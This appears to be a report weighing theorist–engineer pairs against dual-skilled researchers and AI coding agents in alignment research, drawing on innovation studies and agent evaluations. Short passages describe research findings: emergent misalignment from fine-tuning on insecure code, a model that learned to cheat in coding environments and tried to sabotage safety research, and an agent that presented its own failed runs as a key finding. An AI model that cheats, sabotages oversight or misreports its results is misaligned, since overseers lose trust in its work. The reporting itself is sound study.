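A theorist can learn to code instead of working with an engineer. 80,000 Hours says that exceptionally talented people have moved into AI safety from other quantitative fields in less than a year, although others can take several years to build the skills. It also quotes DeepMind's rough test for research engineers, which was whether the applicant could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. Three hundred hours is about eight weeks of full-time work, but that is how long a capable applicant should need for one paper. A mathematician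 who has never trained a network would have to learn a lot first.

If a theorist needs a year to become a competent engineer, learning costs a year's salary. Hiring an engineer costs three years' salary for a three-year project, but only three months' salary for a three-month fellowship. The theorist who learns can reuse the skill on the next project, but will probably work more slowly than a professional and make mistakes a professional would catch. Some engineering, such as the distributed computing behind Anthropic's largest autoencoder, is too hard to learn in spare time.

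An ML researcher can learn the theory instead, as Ji, Wang and Sun did with singular learning theory. This works best once theorists have written the theory down clearly. Early on, when much of it is still in a few people's heads, talking to one of them is probably faster.

A dual-skilled researcher doesn't have to be as good as either specialist. Someone whose ideas are right 30% of the time and whose experiments are sound 60% of the time succeeds on 18% of projects. Two such people on separate projects would average 0.36 successes between them, compared with the pair's 0.32, and wouldn't have to coordinate. The best argument for the pair is that an employer often can't find two such people.

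### A strong result from a team that wasn't built as a pair

In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and six colleagues reported that they had trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and receives code with a security flaw that the answer doesn't mention. The model then gave malicious advice and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. Both OpenAI and Anthropic later followed up on the result.

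The misalignment disappeared when they trained the model on secure code instead. It also mostly disappeared when the users in the examples had asked for the flaws, for instance for a computer-security class. So insecure code alone was not enough to cause the effect. The model seems to have learned from the fact that the code deceived the user.

The study's eight authors, listed in a talk on follow-up work (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, 2025), had mixed backgrounds. Evans, the senior author, has a doctorate in philosophy from MIT, where one supervisor worked on philosophy of science and the other on machine learning (Evans, *Curriculum Vitae*, 2020). Betley had spent more than ten years as a software developer before moving into AI safety in 2023 (MATS, *Jan Betley*). Anna Sztyber-Betley's earlier papers are about diagnosing faults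 in industrial processes (MaRDI portal, *Anna Sztyber*). Xuchan Bao was a doctoral student in machine learning with a degree in engineering (Bao, *Xuchan (Jenny) Bao*). Martín Soto had published in mathematical logic and decision theory (SCAI, *Martin Soto*, 2025) and had a PIBBSS fellowship in 2023 (Soto, *Martín Soto CV*).

Evans had been doing machine-learning research since about 2015, so this is better seen as the work of a dual-skilled researcher than as a success for pairing a philosopher with engineers. In a 2024 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Leading Indicators of AI Danger*, he said he looks for topics that need both conceptual work and experiments. For example, people had discussed whether a language model could be aware of its own situation, but they hadn't defined this awareness and had no way to measure it, so his group tried to define and measure it. He sets aside time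 to think with a pen or a whiteboard, and has spent a lot of time prompting and training models himself. Evans thinks his philosophy training is useful, but he suspects he would have worked this way without it.

The discovery, which Betley describes in *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, owed a lot to luck. The group had submitted a paper on whether models can describe behaviour they have been trained to show, and decided to run more experiments before publishing it. One of the failed experiments in their backlog tested whether a model trained to write insecure code would know that it did so. While trying out the trained model, Betley asked an unplanned question about how aligned it was with human values, and it rated itself much lower than the original model did. Sztyber-Betley suggested checking whether it was actually misaligned. The model refused a dangerous request, but when they asked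 for its thoughts about humans and AIs, it eventually gave a clearly misaligned answer.

The final wording of that last question gets a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time. Someone who asked it ten times would have a 40% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Betley doesn't remember the wording used that day but is sure of having asked far fewer than 100 times. The effect was also very weak with 2,000 training examples, so a smaller dataset would probably have hidden it.

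Evans told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that he knew of no theory that had predicted the result. People the group surveyed before publication hadn't expected it either. This supports the view that alignment needs a steady supply of observations. The theorists' side can reply that the group ran the experiment only because it had a conceptual question about what models know about themselves. Evans later suggested that an assistant who is malicious only when writing code is a strange character that hardly appears in the text models learn from, so training more easily produces one who is bad in general. He says this is not a full explanation.

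The study needed little engineering by the standards of a large AI company, since OpenAI let customers train its models through an online service. Evans argued in 2024 that people overrate how much computing power good safety research needs. But some follow-up work depended on a company's resources. Anthropic used much of its normal training process to train a Claude model in coding environments where it could cheat. The model learned to cheat and became misaligned more broadly. When researchers used it on a real codebase, it tried to sabotage their safety research. Evans says his own team lacks access to the training tools that frontier companies use.

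### Who decides, and whom to hire next

Even a pair of equals has to agree on the next experiment and on when to give up. 80,000 Hours distinguishes research leads, who propose projects and set the direction, from contributors, who carry them out. It says empirical leads need less programming skill than contributors but better judgement and a stronger grasp of theory. A pair can avoid making one person the lead while things go well, but after a disappointing result they will have to decide whether to change the experiment or the idea.

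An engineer who makes that decision may distort the theory to fit whatever is easy to measure. AE Studio's work with Graziano, for example, measured how complex networks were rather than how well agents cooperated. DeepMind's interpretability team drifted towards reconstruction scores with no outside theorist involved, so the temptation to favor easy measurements exists even without a theory to distort.

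Theorists can reply that an easy measurement is often a sensible first step, and that Timaeus's engineers made a difficult quantity measurable instead of settling for an easy one. The theorist can also guard against drift by writing down, before the experiment, which part of the idea it leaves out and which result would count against the rest. When the theorist decides, the danger is closer to the one at MIRI, that few results could show the theory was wrong.

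Complementary skills don't imply equal numbers. Suppose a theorist produces twelve testable predictions a year and an engineer can test three. One theorist then keeps four engineers busy, and hiring a second theorist before the fourth engineer wouldn't increase the number of predictions tested. Someone who thinks only three of the twelve predictions are worth testing would stop at one engineer and look for a better theorist. Pairing can't settle that disagreement, because the two sides disagree about the quality of the theorist's ideas.

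### What employers say they want

Employers seem to want far more experimenters than theorists. According to the report's author, many of the people MATS Research interviewed in 2024 asked for something like 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them, and only one or two Connectors. Safety teams at the largest companies had long backlogs of experiments. Organisations with fewer than ten staff wanted Iterators first and ML engineers second. They had little use for another Connector because they usually existed to pursue their founder's ideas. Those with 10 to 30 staff wanted Amplifiers even more than Iterators. Academics also mainly wanted Iterators, but they valued Connectors more than the companies and small organisations did, particularly for linking current models to older ideas about AI.

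One reader objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. This is a good objection, because an organisation built round one set of ideas will want people to carry them out, even if the field would gain more from a new organisation with different ideas. MATS replied that it had deliberately said little about what new organisations would need.

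Demand had begun to shift by the end of 2025. In a comment on the newer interviews, MATS Research said that AI companies still wanted Iterators but expected AI to replace much of what they do, and were looking for "something more like a Connector/Iterator". These employers would therefore rather hire one person with both skills than pair two specialists. Neither a physics degree nor a machine learning degree guarantees judgement about which research to pursue, which interviewees described as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to teach.

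Managers may be scarcer than either theorists or engineers. Ryan Kidd of MATS called Amplifiers the field's "low hanging fruit" on the podcast Into AI Safety, about 18 months after the first report. Outsiders have responded to the field's appeals for help. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals trying to move into the field. If too few people can supervise these newcomers, adding an engineer to each project won't solve the problem.

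All of this is evidence about what employers think they need. MATS reported general impressions from its interviews rather than counting answers. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, MATS said it had not formally checked.

### The comparisons that would test the argument

To test whether a pair is the best use of the money, someone would have to compare it with each alternative at the same total cost.

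| Alternative to the pair | How to make the cost equal | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| A theorist alone | Give the theorist the engineer's salary to spend on time, training or computing | Whether an engineer adds more than the money would |
| An ML researcher alone | Give the researcher the theorist's salary, including time to study the theory | Whether the theorist adds ideas that the researcher wouldn't reach by reading |
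| A dual-skilled researcher | Allow a higher salary or a longer project | Whether dividing the skills between two people has a net cost |
| Two theorists or two ML researchers | Adjust the length of the project for the difference in salaries | Whether the gain comes from different skills or just from having a colleague |

The comparison with two people who have the same training is easy to forget. Any two people notice each other's mistakes and keep each other working, so a mixed pair may outperform a lone theorist even if the mix of skills doesn't help. A fair comparison also keeps total salary equal, so if an engineer costs twice as much as a theorist, the pair should be compared with three theorists.

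Published successes don't provide these comparisons, partly because programmes choose strong people. MATS Research says ten weeks is too short to train most researchers and that selecting applicants who are "90 percent of the way there" is more reliable. The organisations it interviewed in 2025 were even more selective, hiring mostly people who needed little supervision and had a trusted colleague's recommendation. Many of these people would probably have done good work under any arrangement.

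Failures are also hard to count. Ten successful papers by pairs could come from 20 projects or from 200, which would make the success rate 50% or 5%. The emergent-misalignment study began as a failed experiment, and readers know this only because Betley wrote about it.

Researchers don't agree on what counts as success. 80,000 Hours warns newcomers that, whatever they work on, at least some people in the field will probably think it useless. Some researchers believe certain approaches would increase the danger, so they would consider some projects harmful even if others considered them successful.

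### How many projects a fair test needs

Suppose these problems had solutions, and that an engineer doubled a theorist's chance of success from 10% to 20%. A standard test accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference, and aims for an 80% chance of detecting one that exists. The number of projects needed in each group is

n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

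where p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.20 are the two success rates and p̄ = 0.15 is their average. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and the 80%. This gives about 199 projects in each group, or 398 in all.

PIBBSS would need 17 rounds to run the trial, even if every fellow had a separate project, because its rounds have at most about two dozen fellows. At its estimate of $30,000 per person for three months, a two-person project would cost $60,000 and the whole trial about $24 million. Including every alternative in the table would take six groups and nearly 1,200 projects. A single round of 24 projects, half with engineers and half without, would have a good chance of detecting the benefit only if engineers raised the success rate from 10% to more than 60%.

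Unreliable reviewers increase the number of projects the trial needs. Suppose reviewers recognise 80% of the real successes but also approve 10% of the failures. They would report success rates of 17% and 24% when the true rates were 10% and 20%. To detect this smaller difference, the trial would need about 521 projects in each group.

A more modest trial could measure an outcome that is more common than success, such as the experiment being a sound test of the idea. If engineers raised that rate from 50% to 75%, 58 projects in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Reviewers could judge the experiments without knowing who had worked with an engineer, although they couldn't say whether the ideas had been worth testing. A funder with more requests for engineers than it could meet could run this trial by lottery, lending engineers to the theorists who won and giving the others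 the equivalent in cash.

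## Evidence on mixed teams from other sciences and industries

Nobody appears to have run such a trial in alignment, but innovation researchers have compared mixed teams with some of the same alternatives in comic books, pure mathematics and industrial research. Few of these studies are experiments. In *The Grammar of Diverse Knowledge Combination in Teams*, Boudreau and Kaushik (2024) write that there is little causal evidence on how a team's mix of knowledge affects innovation. They distinguish three possible effects of the mix: members might combine ideas nobody had combined before, each do the part of the work they are trained for, or get on better or worse with each other.

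If the benefit of a mixed team comes from dividing the work, the theorist can write a specification and leave the engineer to implement it, more or less as Aaronson and Kirchner did with the watermark. If it comes from combining ideas, the two have to talk a lot.

### One creator or a team

In *Superman or the Fantastic Four?* (2006), Alva Taylor and Henrich Greve used comic books to study whether varied knowledge is more useful when held by one person or spread across a team. They measured the comics' value by what collectors pay for them. They compared creators who had worked in several genres, such as crime, comedy and fantasy, with teams whose members had that experience between them.

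Big Think's *Lateral thinking* recounts that whether a team or an individual did better depended on the number of genres. Three people with one genre each did better than one person who had worked in two. Above four genres the result reversed, and one person with all that experience outperformed a team whose members had it between them.

A theorist and an engineer bring two main skills, or three if knowledge of alignment counts separately, so by this standard a pair should do well against one researcher with both skills. But the cut-off probably doesn't apply to research, because moving from crime comics to horror comics is much easier than moving from algebraic geometry to distributed computing, and because research results, unlike comic books, can be false.

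Taylor and Greve also found that teams' comics varied more in value than individuals' did. This can be an advantage in research, where a few results matter far more than the rest. Suppose project quality follows a bell curve, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 under one arrangement, and an average of 45 and a standard deviation of 20 under another. If a breakthrough needs a score of 80, the first arrangement produces one in about 0.13% of projects and the second in about 4%. The second also scores below 20 about 11% of the time, compared with 0.13% for the first. A funder can accept those failures if they cost only money, but a flawed safety method that a developer trusts could do more harm.

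In *Different roads to innovation*, an interview with Kardashian (2011), Taylor said that new teams perform unimpressively while their members learn to communicate, but later come close to matching a lone genius. Taylor also said that such a genius can have ten times the creative output of a team, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that teams come close. The claim about new teams is more useful here, because a three-month fellowship could end before a pair gets past its slow start.

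### Pure mathematics after the Soviet collapse

Whether breadth or depth is more useful can depend on how fast a field is changing. Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili showed this in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier* (2019) by treating the collapse of the Soviet Union as a natural experiment, an outside event that changed conditions for some mathematicians much more than for others. Soviet mathematicians had been especially strong in certain subfields, such as integral equations and Fourier analysis, but their government had kept most of their work from foreigners until it suddenly became available around 1990. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when a Soviet mathematician mentioned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

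Teodoridis and colleagues followed 6,358 mathematicians from outside the Soviet Union between 1980 and 2000. They measured the breadth of each person's earlier work as

D = 1 − √(Σₖ sₖ²)

where sₖ is the share of that person's papers in subfield k, out of 33. Someone who published in only one subfield scores 0, and someone who split their papers evenly between two scores 1 − √0.5, or about 0.29. The study counted people with a score of 0 as specialists and the top 10%, who scored above 0.29, as generalists. It measured output by counting each paper as one plus its later citations, so two papers with 10 and 20 citations count as 32.

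The researchers then compared how the two groups' output changed after the collapse, which removes any lasting difference in talent between them. In the subfields that Soviet work affected least, specialists' output fell by 22% relative to generalists'. In the most affected subfields, the change was 83% more favourable to specialists than in the others. Combining the two figures gives

0.78 × 1.83 ≈ 1.43

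so specialists in the fast-moving subfields gained about 43% on generalists. The pattern held when the researchers matched specialists with generalists who had similar publication records. It also held in Japan, where there is no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians, so competition for jobs can't easily explain it.

Collaboration changed too. In the slower subfields, specialists worked less with one another and more with generalists. Specialists in the faster subfields worked more with one another and less with generalists than those in the slower ones did. Teodoridis and colleagues argue that a slow field runs out of new combinations of its own ideas and benefits from outside ones, whereas a fast field has plenty of new material to combine and people who divide their time struggle to keep up.

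Alignment moves fast, with new models every few months. Taken at face value, the study therefore favours people with deep machine-learning expertise over dual-skilled researchers, who have two literatures to follow. It is the strongest evidence from outside alignment against the claim that the field needs newcomers from other disciplines.

The study is less informative about pairs. Its generalists had published in several branches of pure mathematics, whereas Daniel Murfet, for instance, brought deep knowledge of one branch to engineers with deep knowledge of something else. The study included no such combination. Teodoridis and colleagues also warn that a scientific revolution, which overturns a field's assumptions, could destroy the specialists' advantage. Something milder has already happened in interpretability, where expertise in sparse autoencoders lost some of its value within about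 two years.

### The Kinect and the specialists it replaced

In another case, a sudden change helped outsiders by reducing what they needed to know. Microsoft launched the Kinect, a motion-sensing accessory for its Xbox games console, in November 2010, and hackers soon released software that let other computers use it. Until then, researchers who wanted to track movement in three dimensions had to write their own complicated algorithms. The hack makes a good natural experiment because researchers had not expected it.

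Teodoridis (2018), in *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, examined how the cheap sensor changed research teams. The sensor did part of the motion-sensing specialist's job, so teams needed that specialist less. Generalists, researchers with broader knowledge, became more useful as collaborators because specialists from other areas joined in by working with them.

Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, compared the output of individual researchers in computer science and electrical engineering before and after the hack. Researchers produced more, on more varied topics, whether or not they had worked on motion sensing before, but those new to the area gained most. One newcomer, who had studied sound waves, went on to develop ways of detecting seizures in infants from combined audio and video. Existing specialists also found new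 work, and one adapted image-analysis methods to diagnosing malaria and identifying tumours.

Teodoridis and Frank Nagle found that researchers who had published on more diverse topics were three times as likely to adopt a new technology as more specialised ones. Teodoridis (2021) reports this finding in *Don't underestimate the role of generalists in innovation*, a Fortune commentary on hiring for AI and other new technologies, and recommends teams that include both generalists and specialists.

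Specialists gained most from the Soviet papers and newcomers from the Kinect, which may be because the papers added to what a mathematician had to know, while the Kinect let researchers skip something they would otherwise have had to learn. In alignment, each generation of models adds to what an engineer has to know, and better software, including coding agents, removes some of the work. If the software improves faster than the required knowledge grows, a theorist will need an engineer less and might gain more from a colleague with broad knowledge of the field, such as one of the "Connectors" that MATS describes.

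The comparison is limited because the Kinect did one narrow job and anyone could see whether it was tracking an arm correctly. Errors in alignment experiments are usually harder to see. For example, a newcomer would probably have seen nothing wrong with the sampler setting that may have distorted AE Studio's estimates of λ.

### Disciplines, universities and coordination

Much of the difficulty of working in a mixed team may come from distance between members rather than from their different disciplines. Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler (2005) studied 62 collaborations that the US National Science Foundation supported in 1998 and 1999. According to the abstract in NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*, projects whose leaders came from more disciplines reported as many good outcomes as the others, but projects whose leaders came from more universities were less well coordinated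 and reported fewer. Bringing distant researchers together in person helped only slightly.

In 2007 Cummings and Kiesler extended the work to 491 projects. Teams did better when they divided responsibility for tasks and shared knowledge. Teams spread over more universities did less of this, which statistically explained their poorer outcomes. A year later they analysed 3,911 pairs of collaborators and found that people who had already done a project together suffered less from distance and differences in discipline.

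The 2008 study found that differences in discipline were a barrier between individuals, but the 2005 study found no overall penalty for projects that crossed more disciplines. Perhaps the benefits of variety roughly offset the extra effort. Neither result is very precise evidence about alignment, because the projects had already won competitive grants, the 2005 study relied on the projects' self-reports, and two "disciplines" might be as close as two branches of engineering.

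The evidence from other fields suggests some practical choices. A mixed team in one organisation, such as Timaeus or Anthropic's, avoids the difficulties of working across institutions. A mathematician with a grant from the Alignment Project can also avoid them by hiring an engineer at the same university. Fellowship programmes usually introduce strangers and separate them a few months later, so a second project with the same partner might be more valuable than the first.

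Dividing up responsibility can also go too far. *Integrating data science into the translational science research spectrum* (2020) describes a team of data scientists and laboratory researchers who studied substance use disorder. They wrote and worked through problems as a group, instead of asking the statistician to supply a methods section. This gave the data scientists a say in the whole project and meant the laboratory researchers couldn't avoid the methodological details. The team says it also gave everyone a sense of ownership and prevented the usual personality clashes. There was no comparison team, so this account is plausible but untested. Still, working as a group is a sensible precaution against an engineer building a working prototype of the wrong idea. One person can still be responsible for the code while the theorist and the engineer both understand what it does.

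### When outsiders solve the problem

Companies sometimes post research problems online and offer a prize to anyone who can solve them. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2010), in *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 such contests involving more than 12,000 scientists. The problems came from large companies' laboratories, many of which had already tried to solve them. Judges did not know who had submitted each solution. Scientists were more likely to win the further their own field was from the problem's.

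Psychologists have a possible explanation. Teodoridis and colleagues describe a 1942 experiment in which Abraham Luchins gave people a series of water-measuring puzzles that all had the same laborious solution, then puzzles that also had a much simpler one. Nobody who had done the whole series found the simpler solution, but more than 60% of the people he had warned to be careful did. Experience can therefore keep people from seeing an easy answer, and an outsider may find it because they lack that experience. But the warning also helped, so an ML researcher might get some of the same benefit from a colleague of any background who asks whether there is an easier way.

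The contests don't show that a random outsider is better than a random insider, because scientists choose which problems to attempt. *Distance Dilemma in Innovation Crowdsourcing* argues that distance from a field can also discourage people from entering. Suppose 100 insiders and 1,000 outsiders see a problem. Forty insiders enter and 5% of them solve it, while 10 outsiders enter and 10% of them solve it. Outsiders who enter are twice as likely to succeed as insiders who enter, but only 0.1% of all the outsiders who saw the problem solve it, compared with 2% of the insiders.

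The result therefore supports showing good problems to many people more than it supports hiring physicists. It also depended on the companies being able to describe what they wanted and recognise a solution, and Aaronson has found it very difficult to get problems defined this clearly from alignment researchers. The AI Security Institute's lists of open problems for complexity theorists and economists are the closest equivalent, and this method doesn't require pairing theorists with engineers until there is something to test.

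Outsiders won these contests, whereas specialists did better in fast-moving areas of mathematics. This is probably because the companies' own scientists had run out of ideas, as in a slow subfield, while the mathematicians had just received many new ones. If so, an outsider is most useful on alignment problems where the standard methods have stalled, and least useful where ML researchers are still making quick progress.

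### Surprising papers and distant fields

Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, measured how surprising tens of millions of papers and patents were. They built a model that predicts which keywords will appear together in a paper and which journals it will cite together, and counted a paper as surprising if the model gave its combination a low probability. Papers with surprising combinations of keywords were more likely to be among the 10% most cited.

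Shi and Evans also compared three sources of surprise in papers: authors with varied careers, teams of authors from different backgrounds, and researchers publishing far from their home field. The third predicted highly cited papers most strongly. In alignment, these would correspond roughly to a dual-skilled researcher, a pair, and a theorist who takes a method into machine learning and publishes it there, which makes the comparison unusually close to the one this field needs.

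The comparison, however, covers only published papers. Reviewers may be harder on unknown authors from another discipline, so that only their best work gets published. Citations also measure attention rather than truth. A surprising and popular method could still fail to make any AI system safer.

Earlier research on distance between disciplines gave conflicting results, partly because of how impact was measured. *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* (2015) describes a study of Dutch physics in which interdisciplinary programmes received fewer citations than programmes at the core of the subject. The gap was smaller on measures of relative impact. Fields differ in how often their members cite one another, so a physicist who moves into a field with fewer citations can be cited less even if the quality of their work hasn't changed.

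The same problem would affect any count of joint papers by domain scientists and AI researchers. AI has attracted so much attention that a joint paper might gain citations just by being about AI. An evaluator would need to compare it with papers on the same subject by AI researchers alone, and to find out who had the idea and who wrote the code, which a list of authors doesn't show. Highly cited work also isn't necessarily original. *Disentangling the collaboration premium* (2026) cites evidence that international teams are highly cited but tend to produce more conventional work.

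### Flat and hierarchical teams

A theorist and an engineer with suitable skills can still get different results depending on who leads. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, used 89,575 researchers' reports of what they had done on papers to separate leading roles, such as directing the research, from supporting ones, such as collecting data. They then calculated

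L = number of people in leading roles / size of the team

and used other information to estimate L for about 16.4 million papers. A team of five with one leader has an L of 0.2, while one with four leaders has an L of 0.8. Hierarchical teams, which have a low L, produced less novel work and more often developed existing ideas. The people at the top of them also became more productive, and those below them less so.

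In a pair, L is 1 if both people lead and 0.5 if only one does. The study therefore gives some reason to let the engineer help choose the question instead of treating engineering as support. Murfet's collaborators worked roughly this way, since all the authors discussed all aspects of the method. But the study can't rule out that the kind of project determines the kind of team. A group scaling up a known method, as in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, needs many people to follow one plan and would produce less novel work under any structure.

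Unequal power can also help. Luo and Tong (2024), in *Centralization or decentralization?*, surveyed 76 company teams and found that unequal power improved innovation by making coordination easier but harmed it by causing conflict. The overall effect was positive when members regarded the inequality as legitimate. The result is only suggestive because it comes from a one-time survey of company teams. It is compatible with Xu and colleagues' finding if a flat team is better at coming up with a direction and a clear leader is better at carrying it out.

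As a compromise, a pair could follow Taylor's advice in the interview with Kardashian and give each expert the final say on the decisions they are most qualified to make. The theorist would decide whether a proposed measurement still represents the idea, and the engineer would decide whether the experiment measures it properly. They would still have to agree on when to give up, since neither is obviously more qualified to decide that.

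### Mathematicians and ML researchers on knots

In one well-documented pairing from pure mathematics, DeepMind researchers worked with the Oxford mathematicians András Juhász and Marc Lackenby on knot theory in 2021. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, by Alex Davies, Petar Veličković and colleagues, reports their result and a separate one from another branch of mathematics.

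A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space. Mathematicians tell knots apart using invariants, quantities that stay the same however someone moves the loop without cutting it. Some invariants describe the geometry of the space around the knot, such as its volume. Others, including a whole number called the signature (σ), come from algebra. The mathematicians suspected that the two kinds were related but did not know how.

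The team trained a neural network to predict the signature from a list of geometric invariants. It was right for about 78% of the knots it had not seen in training, far better than chance, which suggested that there was a relationship to find. To see which invariants mattered, they calculated for each one

rᵢ = average of |∂L/∂xᵢ|

where L is the network's loss and xᵢ is the value of invariant i. A large rᵢ means that a small change in that invariant would affect the loss a lot. Three numbers stood out. They describe the shape of a tube drawn around the knot, and combine into two quantities, λ along the tube and μ around it. (This λ has nothing to do with the learning coefficient.) Juhász and Lackenby turned them into a new invariant,

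slope = Re(λ/μ)

where Re is the real part of a complex number. The signature was usually close to half the slope.

The team first conjectured that the gap between 2σ and the slope was never more than a constant times the volume, plus another constant. Several large datasets agreed. The mathematicians then constructed knots that broke the rule. They added another invariant, the injectivity radius, which is small when the space around the knot has a very narrow part, and proved that

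|2σ − slope| ≤ c · volume / (injectivity radius)³

for some constant c. The false conjecture shows clearly what the mathematicians contributed beyond the initial question. An ML engineer working alone might have accepted it, because the data supported it.

The project also had two advantages that most alignment research lacks. Software could calculate the correct signature for as many knots as the team wanted, and a single counterexample was enough to reject a conjecture. Simplex has the first advantage when it trains small networks on processes with known answers, but loses it when it moves to language models.

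The project may not have needed specialists in deep learning. The models were small enough to train within hours on a single graphics processor. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argued in a review of the paper that deep learning played a small part in the knot result and that conventional statistics would probably have been enough. If so, a mathematician with a good grasp of statistics could have found the relationship alone. But knot theorists had studied both kinds of invariant for decades before this collaboration without finding it.

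## AI coding agents in the engineer's place

In 2026 a theorist can describe an experiment in plain English and have a coding agent write the program, run it and report the result. If the agent is good enough, the theorist can do without an engineer, much as the Kinect let researchers do without a motion-sensing specialist. But an engineer does many different tasks, and AI may take over some of them years before others. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) splits the research work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it needs little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction. Epoch notes that the ratings are subjective.

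### Code, infrastructure and debugging

Agents are strongest at writing code. To compare how well people and models choose experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) separated the coding from that choice in *TasteVal*. A "Researcher", either a person or a model, described each experiment in words. A "Coder", always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the program, ran it on a single H100 graphics processor and sent back a report. The Researcher never saw the code. They recruited 24 human experts to work this way on eight tasks, in areas such as choosing training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of processor time.

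These experts were in much the same position as a theorist with an agent, and their attempts show that someone can carry out a machine-learning project without writing any of the code. But they all had research experience related to their task, and some had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so they presumably knew what a broken training run looks like, which an algebraic geometer might not know.

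Agents are worse at writing code that other people must maintain. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, tests whether a change is good enough to add to an existing project. Clark reported in *Import AI 461* (June 2026) that Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the hardest tasks and that a newer Claude model had already reached about 30%. Scores have probably risen since. A group like Timaeus needs software that its staff can build on for years, whereas a theorist running a single experiment needs only correct code.

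None of this shows that an agent can manage large-scale infrastructure. TasteVal's experiments each ran on one processor, while Anthropic's engineers had to split an autoencoder across many chips and shuffle petabytes of data. Epoch AI lists keeping large clusters healthy and rescuing training runs that go wrong as separate tasks. A theorist who needs either task done probably still needs an engineer, who will use agents too.

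An agent can debug a program that crashes by reading the error message, changing the code and trying again. But a program that measures the wrong thing can run smoothly with no error message, so someone has to be suspicious of the result to find the bug.

### Controls and artefacts

AI coding agents do not yet question results enough. In October 2026, Epoch tested six models on 11 tasks taken from its staff's work. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, and had one attempt at each task with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models did well at coding and data analysis, but worse at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results.

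*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. If the models were right in 80% of the runs that finished, counting the rest as wrong would give a score of 62% (0.78 × 0.8). A good engineer would catch this kind of mistake, but a theorist who saw only Astra's report would have no reason to doubt the score.

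Hong and colleagues also found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could carry out. Newer models still fall short. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, and none met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities. But Epoch's tasks come from one organisation, and a theorist can question an agent and send work back, which Epoch's testers did not do in October.

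Agents also tend to skip the basic control of measuring how much scores vary between identical runs. In the TasteVal transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts measured this variation first and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Suppose identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, and an agent tries ten changes that have no effect. The best of the ten will score about 1.5 points above the true average by luck alone, and an agent that runs each change once will report that as progress.

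A theorist may be able to get better habits from a coding agent just by asking for them. Jaffe and Sherburn had one model, Claude Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments instead of idling. It then often wrote down numerical predictions in advance and listed the results that would make it abandon a run. It also seemed to use its experiments more efficiently, but the difference could have been due to chance.

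Jaffe and Sherburn found no outright cheating in the final submissions of the four leading models. They used a model to flag submissions that might have broken a task's rules, for example by training on data reserved for validation, and checked those by hand. However, they had designed the tasks to make cheating difficult, and a theorist's own experiment usually won't have that protection.

### Choosing the next experiment

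TasteVal's main result is that a model can now match or beat experts at choosing experiments, at least on problems with a clear score. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the processor time each needed to reach the same result:

M = C_expert(s) / C_model(s)

Here s is the final score of whichever attempt did worse, and each C is the time taken to reach s, except that the weaker attempt's C is its whole time budget. If the best expert finishes after 40 hours with a score that the model reached after 20, M is 2. Averaged over six attempts per task and then over tasks, M was 2.3 for Claude Opus 5.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results on individual tasks often differed by orders of magnitude. The comparison is still demanding because the baseline for each task was the best of at least two experts. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including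 the Coder and processor time, compared with $9,123 for an expert's attempt.

Alignment researchers seldom have such a clear score. To see how much the models depended on one, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation data in four of the tasks. Opus 5.0's M fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be chance, and the 0.54 is an unfair comparison because the experts could see their scores. Still, a drop is what one would expect. Even when a score exists, it can mislead, as DeepMind's interpretability team found with sparse autoencoders.

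The study also tested a division of labour like the one in a pair. When Opus 4.8 both chose the experiments and wrote the code, M was 0.80. When it directed a separate Coder running the same model, M was 0.84. The difference is not meaningful, and each attempt cost nearly twice as much. Two copies of one model have the same skills, so this result is only weak evidence about pairing a theorist with an engineer. It does show that splitting a project between two workers adds expense even when they don't have to schedule meetings.

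### A person with AI against a pair

The most direct comparison of pairs with individuals who have AI comes from an experiment at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company. Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran it between May and July 2024 and reported it in *The Cybernetic Teammate*. The published analysis covers 791 professionals, compared with 776 in the 2025 working paper. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot built on GPT-4. Every pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Participants spent a day developing a solution to a real problem from their own business unit, and expert judges who didn't know how each solution had been produced scored its quality.

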